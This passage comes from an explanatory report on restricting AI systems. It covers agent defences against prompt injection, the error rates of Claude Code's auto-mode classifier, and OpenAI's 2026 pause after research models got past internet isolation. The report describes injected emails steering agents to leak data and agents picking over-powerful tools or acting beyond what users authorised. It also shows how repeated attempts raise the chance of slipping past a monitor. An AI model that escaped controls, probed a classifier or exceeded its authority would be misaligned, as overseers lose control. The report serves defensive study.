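A service can also keep using the AI for an under-tested group but change its role. Grampian let both human readers finish, then had senior staff review every case that only Mia had flagged. The AI could therefore add a recall but couldn't replace a human reader. The senior staff reviewed 1,345 women, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers, so 44 women had further tests that found no cancer. For a group with little evidence, this approach keeps most of the possible benefit, limits the harm mainly to unnecessary tests, and produces the missing data.

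Restricting by equipment has a firmer basis than restricting by patient group. The Scottish update showed directly that new machine software can shift scores. A service can detect a large shift within days, and the image usually records which software was in use. Ethnicity records in UK screening are often incomplete, so a computer could not apply a group rule reliably even if the evidence supported one. A service should limit the AI for a group when there are signs that it performs worse for them, but when evidence is merely scarce, the extra-check arrangement is better than excluding the group.

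Equipment rules can still exclude people indirectly. If a rural clinic has an unusual machine that nobody has tested, all its patients lose access to the AI. Whoever maintains the list should record which patients each untested combination serves, and start testing with the combinations whose patients have the least access to other care.

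## Language-model agents that lose tools after reading untrusted content

The operator of a language-model agent can record where text came from, much as a breast-screening service can check which machine produced an image before its AI reads it. The agent can then keep reading mail from strangers, but once it has read any, it can no longer send mail or move money.

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's request and a list of tools, such as a mail search or a bank transfer. It then either answers or requests a *tool call*, which names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as an email's recipient and text. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the *context*, the text the model works from, and the loop repeats. Because the model can only request a call, the software can refuse to run it.

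An agent's context mixes the user's words with text from other people, and models don't reliably tell the two apart. *Prompt injection* is text in a web page, email or document that the model treats as an instruction, although the user never gave it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to send a manager a summary of recent emails. If one of those emails contains a prompt injection, the agent may send private emails to an outsider.

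These agents can leave their tested range when their context becomes less trustworthy. Developers can test an agent on thousands of honest emails and still learn little about how it handles one written to mislead it.

An operator can restrict an agent's tools based on where a text came from, without having to decide whether the text is malicious. An alternative is to train a second model to spot malicious text, but *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three such detectors on a standard benchmark and found that they missed many attacks and flagged much harmless text.

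### Labels for trust and secrecy

The simplest version has two trust levels, 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, and software outside the model applies it as follows.

1. The user's request sets the context's trust level, *c*, to 1.
2. Every item *x* that a tool returns carries a trust label, *t*(*x*), which depends on its source.
3. When *x* enters the context, *c* becomes min(*c*, *t*(*x*)).
4. Every tool *f* has a minimum level, *m*(*f*). Searching a calendar might need 0 and sending mail 1.
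5. If the model requests *f* while *c* < *m*(*f*), the software blocks the call or asks the user.

The context's trust level can fall but never rise, so one untrusted item lowers it for the rest of the session. Whatever the model writes gets the same level, because nobody can be sure which parts of the context influenced that output.

Secret data needs a matching rule. Each item carries the set of people who may read it, and the context's set, *S*, contains only those who may read everything in it. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan another, then only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. A call that sends information to a group of recipients *R* may go ahead only if

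R ⊆ S

The two rules prevent different failures. With the secrecy rule alone, a misled agent could still delete files or send Ben the wrong ones. An agent that nobody has misled could still mail a confidential file to the wrong person if it had only the trust rule. Even with both rules, a small amount of information can leak, because outsiders can sometimes learn from which tool calls an agent makes. For example, an agent that books a visit to a cancer clinic after reading a private letter reveals something about the letter, whatever it enters in the booking form.

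Suppose Maria asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's mail, which includes a message from a stranger. She then asks it to forward a budget file to her colleague Tom. Only Maria and Tom may read the file.

| Event | Trust rule | Secrecy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Maria asks for a summary | Context is trusted | Anyone may read the context |
| The assistant reads the stranger's message | Context is untrusted | Only Maria and the stranger may read it |
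| Maria asks for the file to go to Tom, and the assistant opens it | Context is untrusted | Only Maria may read it |
| The assistant requests the email to Tom | Blocked, because sending needs a trusted context | Blocked, because Tom may not read the stranger's message |

Both rules block an email that Maria wanted. This is a false alarm if the stranger's message was harmless, but if it contained an instruction to send the file elsewhere, the same rules would have kept the file safe without anybody recognising the instruction. Maria can approve the email herself, or start a new session and ask only for the forwarding, which doesn't require the stranger's message.

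### How much work the labels block

The main objection to labels is that an agent will soon have only its harmless tools left if everything untrusted it reads permanently lowers the trust level of its context. People use agents largely to read mail, web pages and shared documents, which are the material most likely to be untrusted.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft measured this loss in completed tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) settings, and 36 tasks that an attacker wants done. They compared an unprotected agent, one that enforced labels, and FIDES, their design to reduce the loss. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack.

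| Setting | No protection | Labels alone | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Labels alone halved the work the agent completed, but 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against the agents with enforced labels. Travel tasks avoided this loss because many travel tools could run in an untrusted context as long as no secrets leaked. The loss therefore depends heavily on the minimum trust level assigned to each tool.

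### Keeping untrusted text out of the context

FIDES reduces the loss by hiding untrusted text from the main model. When a tool returns an item that would lower the context's level, the software stores the item and gives the model only a name for it, such as "body of email 3". The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the text.

In Maria's case, the assistant would send the stranger's message by name to a second, isolated model that has no tools. That model writes the summary, and the software stores it under a name too, until showing it to Maria. The main context remains trusted, so the assistant may forward the file. The email to Tom contains nothing from the stranger, so the secrecy rule also allows it.

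Hiding text also lets the software check each argument of a tool call separately. An operator can require that the choice of tool and the email's recipient come from a trusted context, while allowing the body to contain text from a web search. An outsider could then influence the body of the email but could not change the recipient.

Some tasks require the main model to get information from the hidden text. If Maria asks the assistant to add any meeting request to her calendar, the main model needs to be told whether the text contains one. FIDES can have the isolated model answer yes or no. That answer is too short to carry an instruction, so the operator can let the agent keep its tools after reading it. A stranger could still cause a false "yes" and put an unwanted meeting in the calendar. Ten yes-or-no answers together can distinguish 1,024 cases, so a careful policy would also limit how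 many the agent may request. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo test because few of the tasks needed it.

With its rules enforced, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than labels alone, but 34 points fewer than the unprotected agent. The agent lost about 24 of those 34 points even with enforcement switched off, because GPT-4o handled the design badly, confusing the names of hidden items or making unnecessary calls. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with GPT-4o's 41%. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably lose fewer tasks this way, but they still couldn't complete tasks that the rules forbid.

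The perfect defence record needs two qualifications. First, AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues treated as untrusted every type of field that the benchmark's attacks used. An operator has no such list and must label each data source in advance, and wrongly marking one as trusted would defeat the rule. Second, Costa and colleagues reviewed the remaining successful attacks by hand and excluded some, including those that changed text without changing the agent's course of action. A stranger's message could still make the isolated model write a false summary for Maria.

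Some of the blocked work is hard to recover. In many banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment, but a label can't establish whether the file is genuine. Costa and colleagues classify about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as depending on the content of the data, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

In another banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged transactions by their amounts and dates and never opened the untrusted descriptions, so it completed the task without breaking a rule. However, it used less information than a careful person would have, and a completion rate doesn't measure that.

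### Fixing the plan before reading anything

An agent can also plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) recommend that one component write the whole plan from the user's request and another carry it out, so that text the agent reads later can't add a step. The second component also receives only the tool its current step requires, so it has no access to email while it is using a calculator.

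*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenTRIM as similarly restricting which tools the agent can see at each step. The restriction applies to whole tools, so it would remove the mail tool during a calculation but would not limit who the agent can email when a step requires mail.

A fixed plan doesn't protect the data that flows through it. If the plan is to summarise a web page and email the summary to the chief executive, a false statement on the page can still end up in the email. The plan may also turn out to be wrong once the work starts, but an agent that rewrites its plan after reading untrusted text loses the protection of a fixed plan.

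CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, also controls the flow of data. It uses the user's request to determine the agent's steps and how data may move between them, so untrusted data can't change which steps the agent takes. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent's internals and makes the agent less useful.

### Progent: permissions that follow the task

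*Least privilege* is the security principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. An agent's job changes with every request, and often during one, so its permissions should shrink and grow with the task. Any growth should require explicit approval.

Progent, by Shi and colleagues, limits an agent's tool calls with a list of rules about tools and their arguments. The software blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

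In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes new rules that allow both. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, another rule change limits its posts to that name. If the agent then follows an instruction in one of the emails to forward the inbox, the call fails because no rule allows it to send mail.

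The model that proposes the changes also reads untrusted text, and an attacker might mislead it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned in March 2026 that Progent's updates could loosen its limits in this way. In a version from May, a solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, compares the calls allowed by the old list, *P*, with those allowed by the new one, *P′*. If

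P′ ⊆ P

the change only removes permissions and takes effect at once. A change that adds permissions has to wait for approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and 1.0% against the agent with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that task completion stayed close to the unprotected agent's on both.

Shi and colleagues obtained these figures by approving every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Since the approval step stopped nothing, the low attack rate shows that the policy-writing model was hard to mislead. Refusing every expansion lowered the rate further. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first list and each expansion, although they assumed that the reviewer was highly aware of security.

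Only 6% of the changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so a user would receive about one approval request on average in a task with 20 changes. Keeping requests infrequent matters because people who receive many start to approve them by habit.

Progent keeps more of the agent's usefulness than FIDES because it lets an agent act after reading untrusted text, provided the tool call fits the task. It is weaker against attacks that also appear to fit the task. Most of its failures on ASB involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those the user's task needed. FIDES would handle such a case by checking where the request for the call came from. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the teams built different agents and Shi and colleagues left out two of AgentDojo's travel attacks.

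Newer models also resist more attacks without an added defence. On AgentDojo, 6.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, succeeded when it had no defence, and Progent lowered this to 0.5%.

### Elastic least privilege: a budget for power

Rules that judge each tool call separately can miss the combined effect of many permitted calls. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and identified limits on these combined effects as one of the main unresolved gaps.

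*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes filling this gap with a budget. Its example is a coding assistant for GitHub, a site where developers store software in repositories. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach.

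Under *elastic least privilege*, the agent permanently holds a small set of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, within bounds that its owner sets. Every borrowed permission costs units from a budget for as long as the agent holds it:

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Here *w* is the power of each permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps asking. The multiplier *s* depends on how many elements of a forbidden combination the session has: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change or send things outside. It is 1.5 with one element and 3 with two, and the software always refuses the third.

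Suppose the assistant has read public issues, which count as untrusted input, and now has to repair some public code. Permission to read the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to change the code adds a second element of the forbidden combination, so the two permissions together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that holds both for 20 minutes uses 240 units. An agent that reads for six minutes and then adds write access for another six uses 93, including a small extra amount for the second request.

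The forbidden combination is a coarser form of the trust and secrecy labels. It applies for the whole session, even after the agent has returned the permissions. An assistant that has read public issues and private code therefore can't publish anything, even if its user wants to move some of that code to a public repository. The owner would have to grant an exception or have a trusted process pass cleaned-up material to a separate session.

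Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa illustrate the design with a short simulation and report no benchmark results. In the simulated attack, banning the combination kept the private code from leaving. The budget gave weaker protection, since the misled agent held eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before the units ran out. Copying a file takes seconds, so an operator should use an outright ban, or approval for each use, wherever misuse can't be undone.

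### Agents that choose more power than they need

The budget helps most if agents choose the weaker tool whenever it is sufficient. In their proposal, Parkinson and colleagues cite tests by Yang, Bu and colleagues on 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than the task required in more than 30% of cases.

Each scenario in that benchmark, ToolPrivBench, offers six tools that can all do the job. In one scenario, the agent must record an employee's new manager. Three tools make the change through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications. The other three are more powerful and bypass those checks, for instance by writing straight to the database. The first call to each normal tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works, so the agent never needs a more powerful tool.

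These scenarios involve no attacker. The agents seek more power because something went wrong. Failures also happen in ordinary work, although the benchmark causes one every time. Restrictions outside the model therefore reduce the damage from mistakes as well as from prompt injection.

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues reran the scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description stating how powerful the tool was. The notes reduced premature use of the powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while notes about response times in the same format had no such effect. On most models, the notes mainly delayed the choice of a powerful tool until the agent had tried the normal ones. Adding an instruction to use the least power helped further. In the best result, the share of scenarios that an agent completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Notes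 and instructions are easy to add, but neither guarantees that a model will avoid powerful tools, so an operator who needs a firm limit has to enforce it in software.

### What the designs cost users

| Design | What narrows the agent's options | What it acts on | Main cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Content with a lower label | Data and single arguments | 50% of AgentDojo tasks completed, against 84% without protection |
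| CaMeL | A plan made from the user's request | Steps and the flow of data between them | Lower usefulness, and a rebuilt agent |
| Progent | New information about the task | Tools and their arguments | Approval for about 6% of rule changes |
| AgenTRIM | Each new step | Whole tools | Delay if the filter hides a tool the step needs |
| Elastic least privilege | Expired loans, an empty budget or a forbidden combination | Permissions on particular resources | Exceptions for work that mixes private and public material |

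Finer restrictions did better than coarse ones in the tests that compared them. AgentDojo includes a defence in which a model picks the tools for a task at the start and removes the rest. In Costa and colleagues' test, 20 attacks still succeeded against it. Shi and colleagues found that it let through more attacks than Progent and blocked more legitimate work. Because this defence doesn't check the arguments of tool calls, it must either remove the mail tool from a task that needs it or let the agent send mail to anyone.

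OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for ChatGPT, is a deliberately coarse restriction. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns some features off entirely. It applies as soon as someone switches it on, regardless of what the agent has read. Someone who expects targeted attacks may gladly accept that, because the setting doesn't rely on labels or on judgements about individual tool calls. Most people would lose useful features on many days when nobody was attacking them.

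False blocking can also vary between systems. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels tools and agents and uses rules to block a call, ask the user or let it through. No attack succeeded in the tests, and the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that keeps applications apart, completed up to 34% fewer tasks and wrongly stopped up to 20% of legitimate work that needed several tools. These figures come from Ji, Wu and colleagues, who designed the competing system. They measured security on one pair of benchmarks and usefulness on another, so their results don't show how often the rules would block legitimate work in the settings where they stopped the attacks.

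Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should judge such systems on wrongly refused calls and the burden on users, as well as on security. An operator can estimate the first two before enforcing any rules. For a few weeks of ordinary work, the software could log each call that it would have blocked or sent for approval, but let the call proceed. The operator could then see which tools and sources would cause the most interruptions and correct their labels before enforcement begins. The new rules would not protect the agent during those weeks, so the trial should exclude payments and other irreversible actions.

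## Computer-using agents: automatic permission checks and loss of internet access

Besides using trust labels, which restrict an agent according to what it has read, Anthropic and OpenAI restrict agents according to what they do. In Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer, a second model checks risky actions during each session. In September 2026, OpenAI imposed a much broader restriction that stopped work on its most capable models across the company.

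### Why asking every time adds little safety

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops to ask permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. A developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. Users were accepting 93% of them in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

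Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is *approval fatigue*, the counterpart of the alert fatigue that made hospital staff dismiss sepsis warnings.

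The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both the tester and the check for every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, an increase of less than one percentage point.

The testers may have been less careful than developers usually are, since they had no project of their own to lose. But the commands were clearly dangerous, while a harmful action in real work often looks like a sensible next step.

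Constant prompts also encourage people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can run almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Requiring approval for every action can therefore leave many users with fewer checks than a more selective rule would.

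### How the automatic check decides

Anthropic's alternative, *auto mode*, became the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and recent versions of Claude Code extend this to interactive sessions on all plans. The current documentation, Anthropic's *permission modes*, describes a fixed order of decisions:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
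2. The agent may read files and edit those in its working folder without asking, apart from certain protected files. The first time it reads a file outside that folder, it has to ask.
3. A second model, the *classifier*, judges almost everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for another way to do the job.

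Edits in the working folder can skip the classifier because developers normally keep earlier versions of their code and can undo a bad change. The classifier mainly checks actions that are harder to reverse or that affect other people. By default, it blocks the agent from sending sensitive data outside, changing live systems, merging unapproved code or permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It allows the agent to install software the project already lists and to save changes to most branches of the project's own repository.

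The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might sway the classifier, and the results that tools return, because they could contain a prompt injection. As a result, if a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

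The classifier has to judge whether the user authorised an action as well as whether it is dangerous. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, which auto mode would block because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case inside Anthropic, an agent that needed read-only access to billing records requested a role with full administrative control, and the classifier stopped it.

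Users can also restrict the agent further in ordinary language. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks any attempt to upload code until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the reason for it has passed. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the restriction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a written rule for any restriction that must be guaranteed.

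### How often the classifier is wrong

The March design has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second reasons step by step, but only about actions the first has flagged. Anthropic published error rates for both.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions wrongly allowed | Simulated data leaks wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
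| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions. The second comes from 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and the third from 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

The second stage cut the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to 40, but more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through, to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. The 17% figure is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

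These figures are for an older version that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. The default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the same measurements for it. Anthropic's August results are newer but measure different things. The 11% of commands missed in the tester study were all clearly dangerous. The classifier missed 12% of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted into records of real coding work. That fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public.

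An outside test of auto mode, also with Sonnet 4.6, produced much worse results. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers built 128 scenarios that varied the risk of the setting and how many objects an action could affect. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones. Some actions never reach the classifier, but among the kinds it does review, it still missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the agent's authority. The gap between 17% and 81% suggests that the error rate depends heavily on the mix of cases, so a company should test the classifier on its own work before relying on either number.

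Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, although users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The figures also depend partly on a model's grading of the harm.

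### What happens after repeated refusals

A single block is like the runway monitor's rejection of one picture, since the agent can continue with other actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. This pause is a full restriction because it covers actions the agent has not yet requested. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt. The user can't change either threshold.

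A threshold of three blocks in a row makes sense if false alarms are rare. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and independent errors, the classifier would block three harmless actions in a row about once in 16 million tries. A run of three therefore almost always has a common cause. Either the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't, or the classifier lacks a fact about the user's systems. Anthropic reports that the cause is usually the missing fact.

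The classifier also blocks some legitimate work because it lacks relevant facts. Initially, it treats only the working folder and its linked repositories as trusted. According to Anthropic, it blocks the agent from writing to a team's cloud storage or the company's other repositories until someone adds them to its settings. The user can answer the prompt in seconds, but the same block may return the next day unless someone changes the settings.

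A limit on repeated blocks also reduces the danger from misses. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and an agent tries three different routes to the same harmful result, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

With 20 attempts it would be about 98%. The attempts are not fully independent, because a classifier that detects one harmful route may also detect the next, but repeated attempts still make an agent more likely to get past an imperfect check.

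This matters most for unattended runs, where nobody is there to answer a prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either threshold. Under the current rules, it refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. Users are less likely to lose a night's work to a few false alarms, but an agent that keeps looking for a way around a block no longer has to stop. Users who leave an agent running overnight should therefore rely on firm rules and an isolated environment, which don't weaken with repeated attempts.

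### OpenAI's pause and offline training

Research models at OpenAI got past the controls separating them from the internet in July 2026 and again, to a limited extent, in September. The company stopped the September training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. These dates come from OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, as summarised in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

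OpenAI's safety argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A gap in the network controls made the first assumption false. The wide restriction was justified because other runs might have relied on the same controls, and stopping only the run that had found the gap would have left any such runs exposed.

OpenAI made lifting the pause conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more simulated attacks on the system. It also added blocks in two independent layers. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not restart the affected run and planned a new one with more training against such behaviour. OpenAI decided for itself when it had met the conditions, as Waymo did with its first two freeway restrictions.

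OpenAI restored work in smaller steps after an earlier restriction. Following the July incident, it paused research jobs in which its leading models could run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of job separately. It moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first. OpenAI separately paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

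In the autumn, OpenAI made one of the restrictions permanent. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, in the kind of offline environment that *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. The September run should already have been offline, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live one, so the main change is in enforcement. One layer limits what the model may do, a second isolates its work from the underlying computer, and a third cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has its strongest models continually attack these layers to look for gaps.

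The rule covers only the research stage. Once a model has passed a safety review, staff can use it with access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Giving a model internet access thus requires new evidence about the model and its safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should also need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

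### A switch that works within 35 seconds

OpenAI also built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects every research job that runs a model, including those used for training and evaluation. It acts on the shared computers that produce the model's output, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop button. There is a delay because those computers store a job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again.

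If Control Room itself fails, frontier research jobs lose their model output too. On a smaller scale, Claude Code likewise refuses to run an action when Anthropic's servers return no verdict on it. This approach is cautious, but a fault in Control Room could interrupt every frontier research job at once, even though no model had done anything wrong.

Stopping a model's output may not stop a program the model has already started. That program could keep copying files or sending requests until someone shuts down the environment it runs in.

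### Speed, precision and lost work

Claude Code's classifier checks an action before it happens, which adds a short wait. OpenAI's switch is used after a model has done something suspicious, and the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system decides to stop it. In September, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job did not stop until two and a half hours had passed, as 日本時事新聞 reported. A faster switch would have removed little of that delay if staff spent most of it deciding what to do.

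Under a rule OpenAI set in August, when monitoring signals a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false and should otherwise pause the activity. If that rule covered the September alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. Since then, OpenAI has made jobs stop automatically when monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet. If detection again took 15 minutes, the whole response would take about 16 minutes.

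Even short delays matter when many agents work together. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. If each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 more actions in 35 seconds and 9 million in two and a half hours. Blocking an action beforehand is therefore much safer when a single action can do lasting harm, and OpenAI's offline environments now do this for internet access. The switch is a backup for harms the barriers don't prevent.

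Claude Code's check is also more precise, since it can refuse one command and let the rest of the session continue. OpenAI's September pause stopped many jobs that had not caused any problem. Control Room can stop a single job, so OpenAI could avoid a wide pause if a future problem were confined to one job. It would still need a wide pause if the fault lay in something that many jobs share.

The two restrictions burden different people. A false alarm in Claude Code usually means one retry for a developer. The September pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models, so the direct disruption was to OpenAI's own research.

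Anthropic has published more about the effect on ordinary work, mostly about increases in output. It reports that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more *pull requests* (proposed changes to a shared program). People who choose the mode may already be more productive or have more suitable tasks, and the number of changes is an imperfect measure of their value.

About 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal. Anthropic also cites this figure as evidence that the check is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but it doesn't show that, because false alarms alone could account for it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with only 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one wrong refusal. Somebody has to review a sample of refusals to separate the useful ones from the needless ones. Anthropic does not appear to have published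 such a review for its customers, or data on how often sessions reach the limit on blocks and how many tasks users then abandon.

OpenAI has disclosed less. In August it wrote that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model activity being monitored, but did not disclose what share of its computing it was monitoring. By November it was monitoring all research use of its frontier models, so the total computing used for monitoring was probably higher than in August.

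OpenAI has acknowledged that the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It does not appear to have published how many jobs stopped, how much computing capacity sat idle, how much work it lost with the abandoned run or whether the pause delayed a release. Other developers considering a similar rule would need this information to judge how much it might set them back.

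## Deciding when to restrict: warning time, misses and false alarms

A trigger can take effect before any harm occurs, as when a trust label blocks an agent's tool call, or hours after a problem starts, as in OpenAI's September incident. The table compares the triggers in the earlier cases.

| Case | Signal | Who or what decides | Warning time | Known misses | Known false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
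| Waymo, floods | Weather alerts and forecasts | Waymo | None in Atlanta, about a day in late November | A street flooded before any alert; cars got stuck on 18 November | Unknown, because paused cars meet no floods |
| Waymo, freeways | Cars entering construction zones | Waymo, then the California DMV | None | About five months of public trips before the first reported entry | None reported |
| San Francisco power cut | A surge in requests for remote help | Waymo | None | Lights were dark from noon, but rides continued until evening | None reported |
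| Tesla's FSD | Camera images | Software, then the driver | Very little or none in the crashes NHTSA reviewed | Late or missing warnings | No public figures |
| Sepsis alerts | Nurses' complaints | A hospital committee | None | Complaints don't reveal missing alerts | Possible, if the patients really were sicker |
| Breast screening (proposed rule) | The X-ray machine's software version | Software with a list | Before the AI reads the image | Changed image settings, ageing detectors | Updates that leave the AI's scores unchanged |
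| Agents with trust labels | The source of a text | Software | Before the tool call | Sources wrongly marked as trusted | Completed tasks fell from 84% to 42% |
| Claude Code | The agent's proposed action | A second model | Before the action | 17% of overeager actions | 0.4% of harmless actions |
| OpenAI's research models | Signs that a model had reached the internet | OpenAI staff | None | None disclosed | The wide pause also stopped jobs with no known problem |

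### Signals of conditions and signals of harm

Forecasts, software versions and trust labels describe conditions, so an operator can act on them before the system makes a mistake, but only if somebody already suspects that the condition matters. The researchers in Scotland linked Mia's behaviour to an update of the X-ray machines only after the system's recall rate had jumped.

Incidents and complaints are signals of harm. They can reveal a problem even when nobody understands its cause, as when Michigan's nurses reported too many sepsis alerts. But somebody has to suffer the harm first, and rare failures may take months to appear. An operator that relies on signals of conditions still needs signals of harm to find conditions it has overlooked.

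A monitor can also check the model itself. In the runway study, Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors separately, and each stopped errors on 4% to 5% of all images. The monitor that checked for unusual values inside the network wrongly rejected about 7% of images, compared with about 16% for the check on flight position and 15% for the check on image properties. But when heavy noise made the network wrong on 82% of images, the internal monitor stopped errors on only 5%, which shows that, like Tesla's visibility check, it can fail together with the system it monitors.

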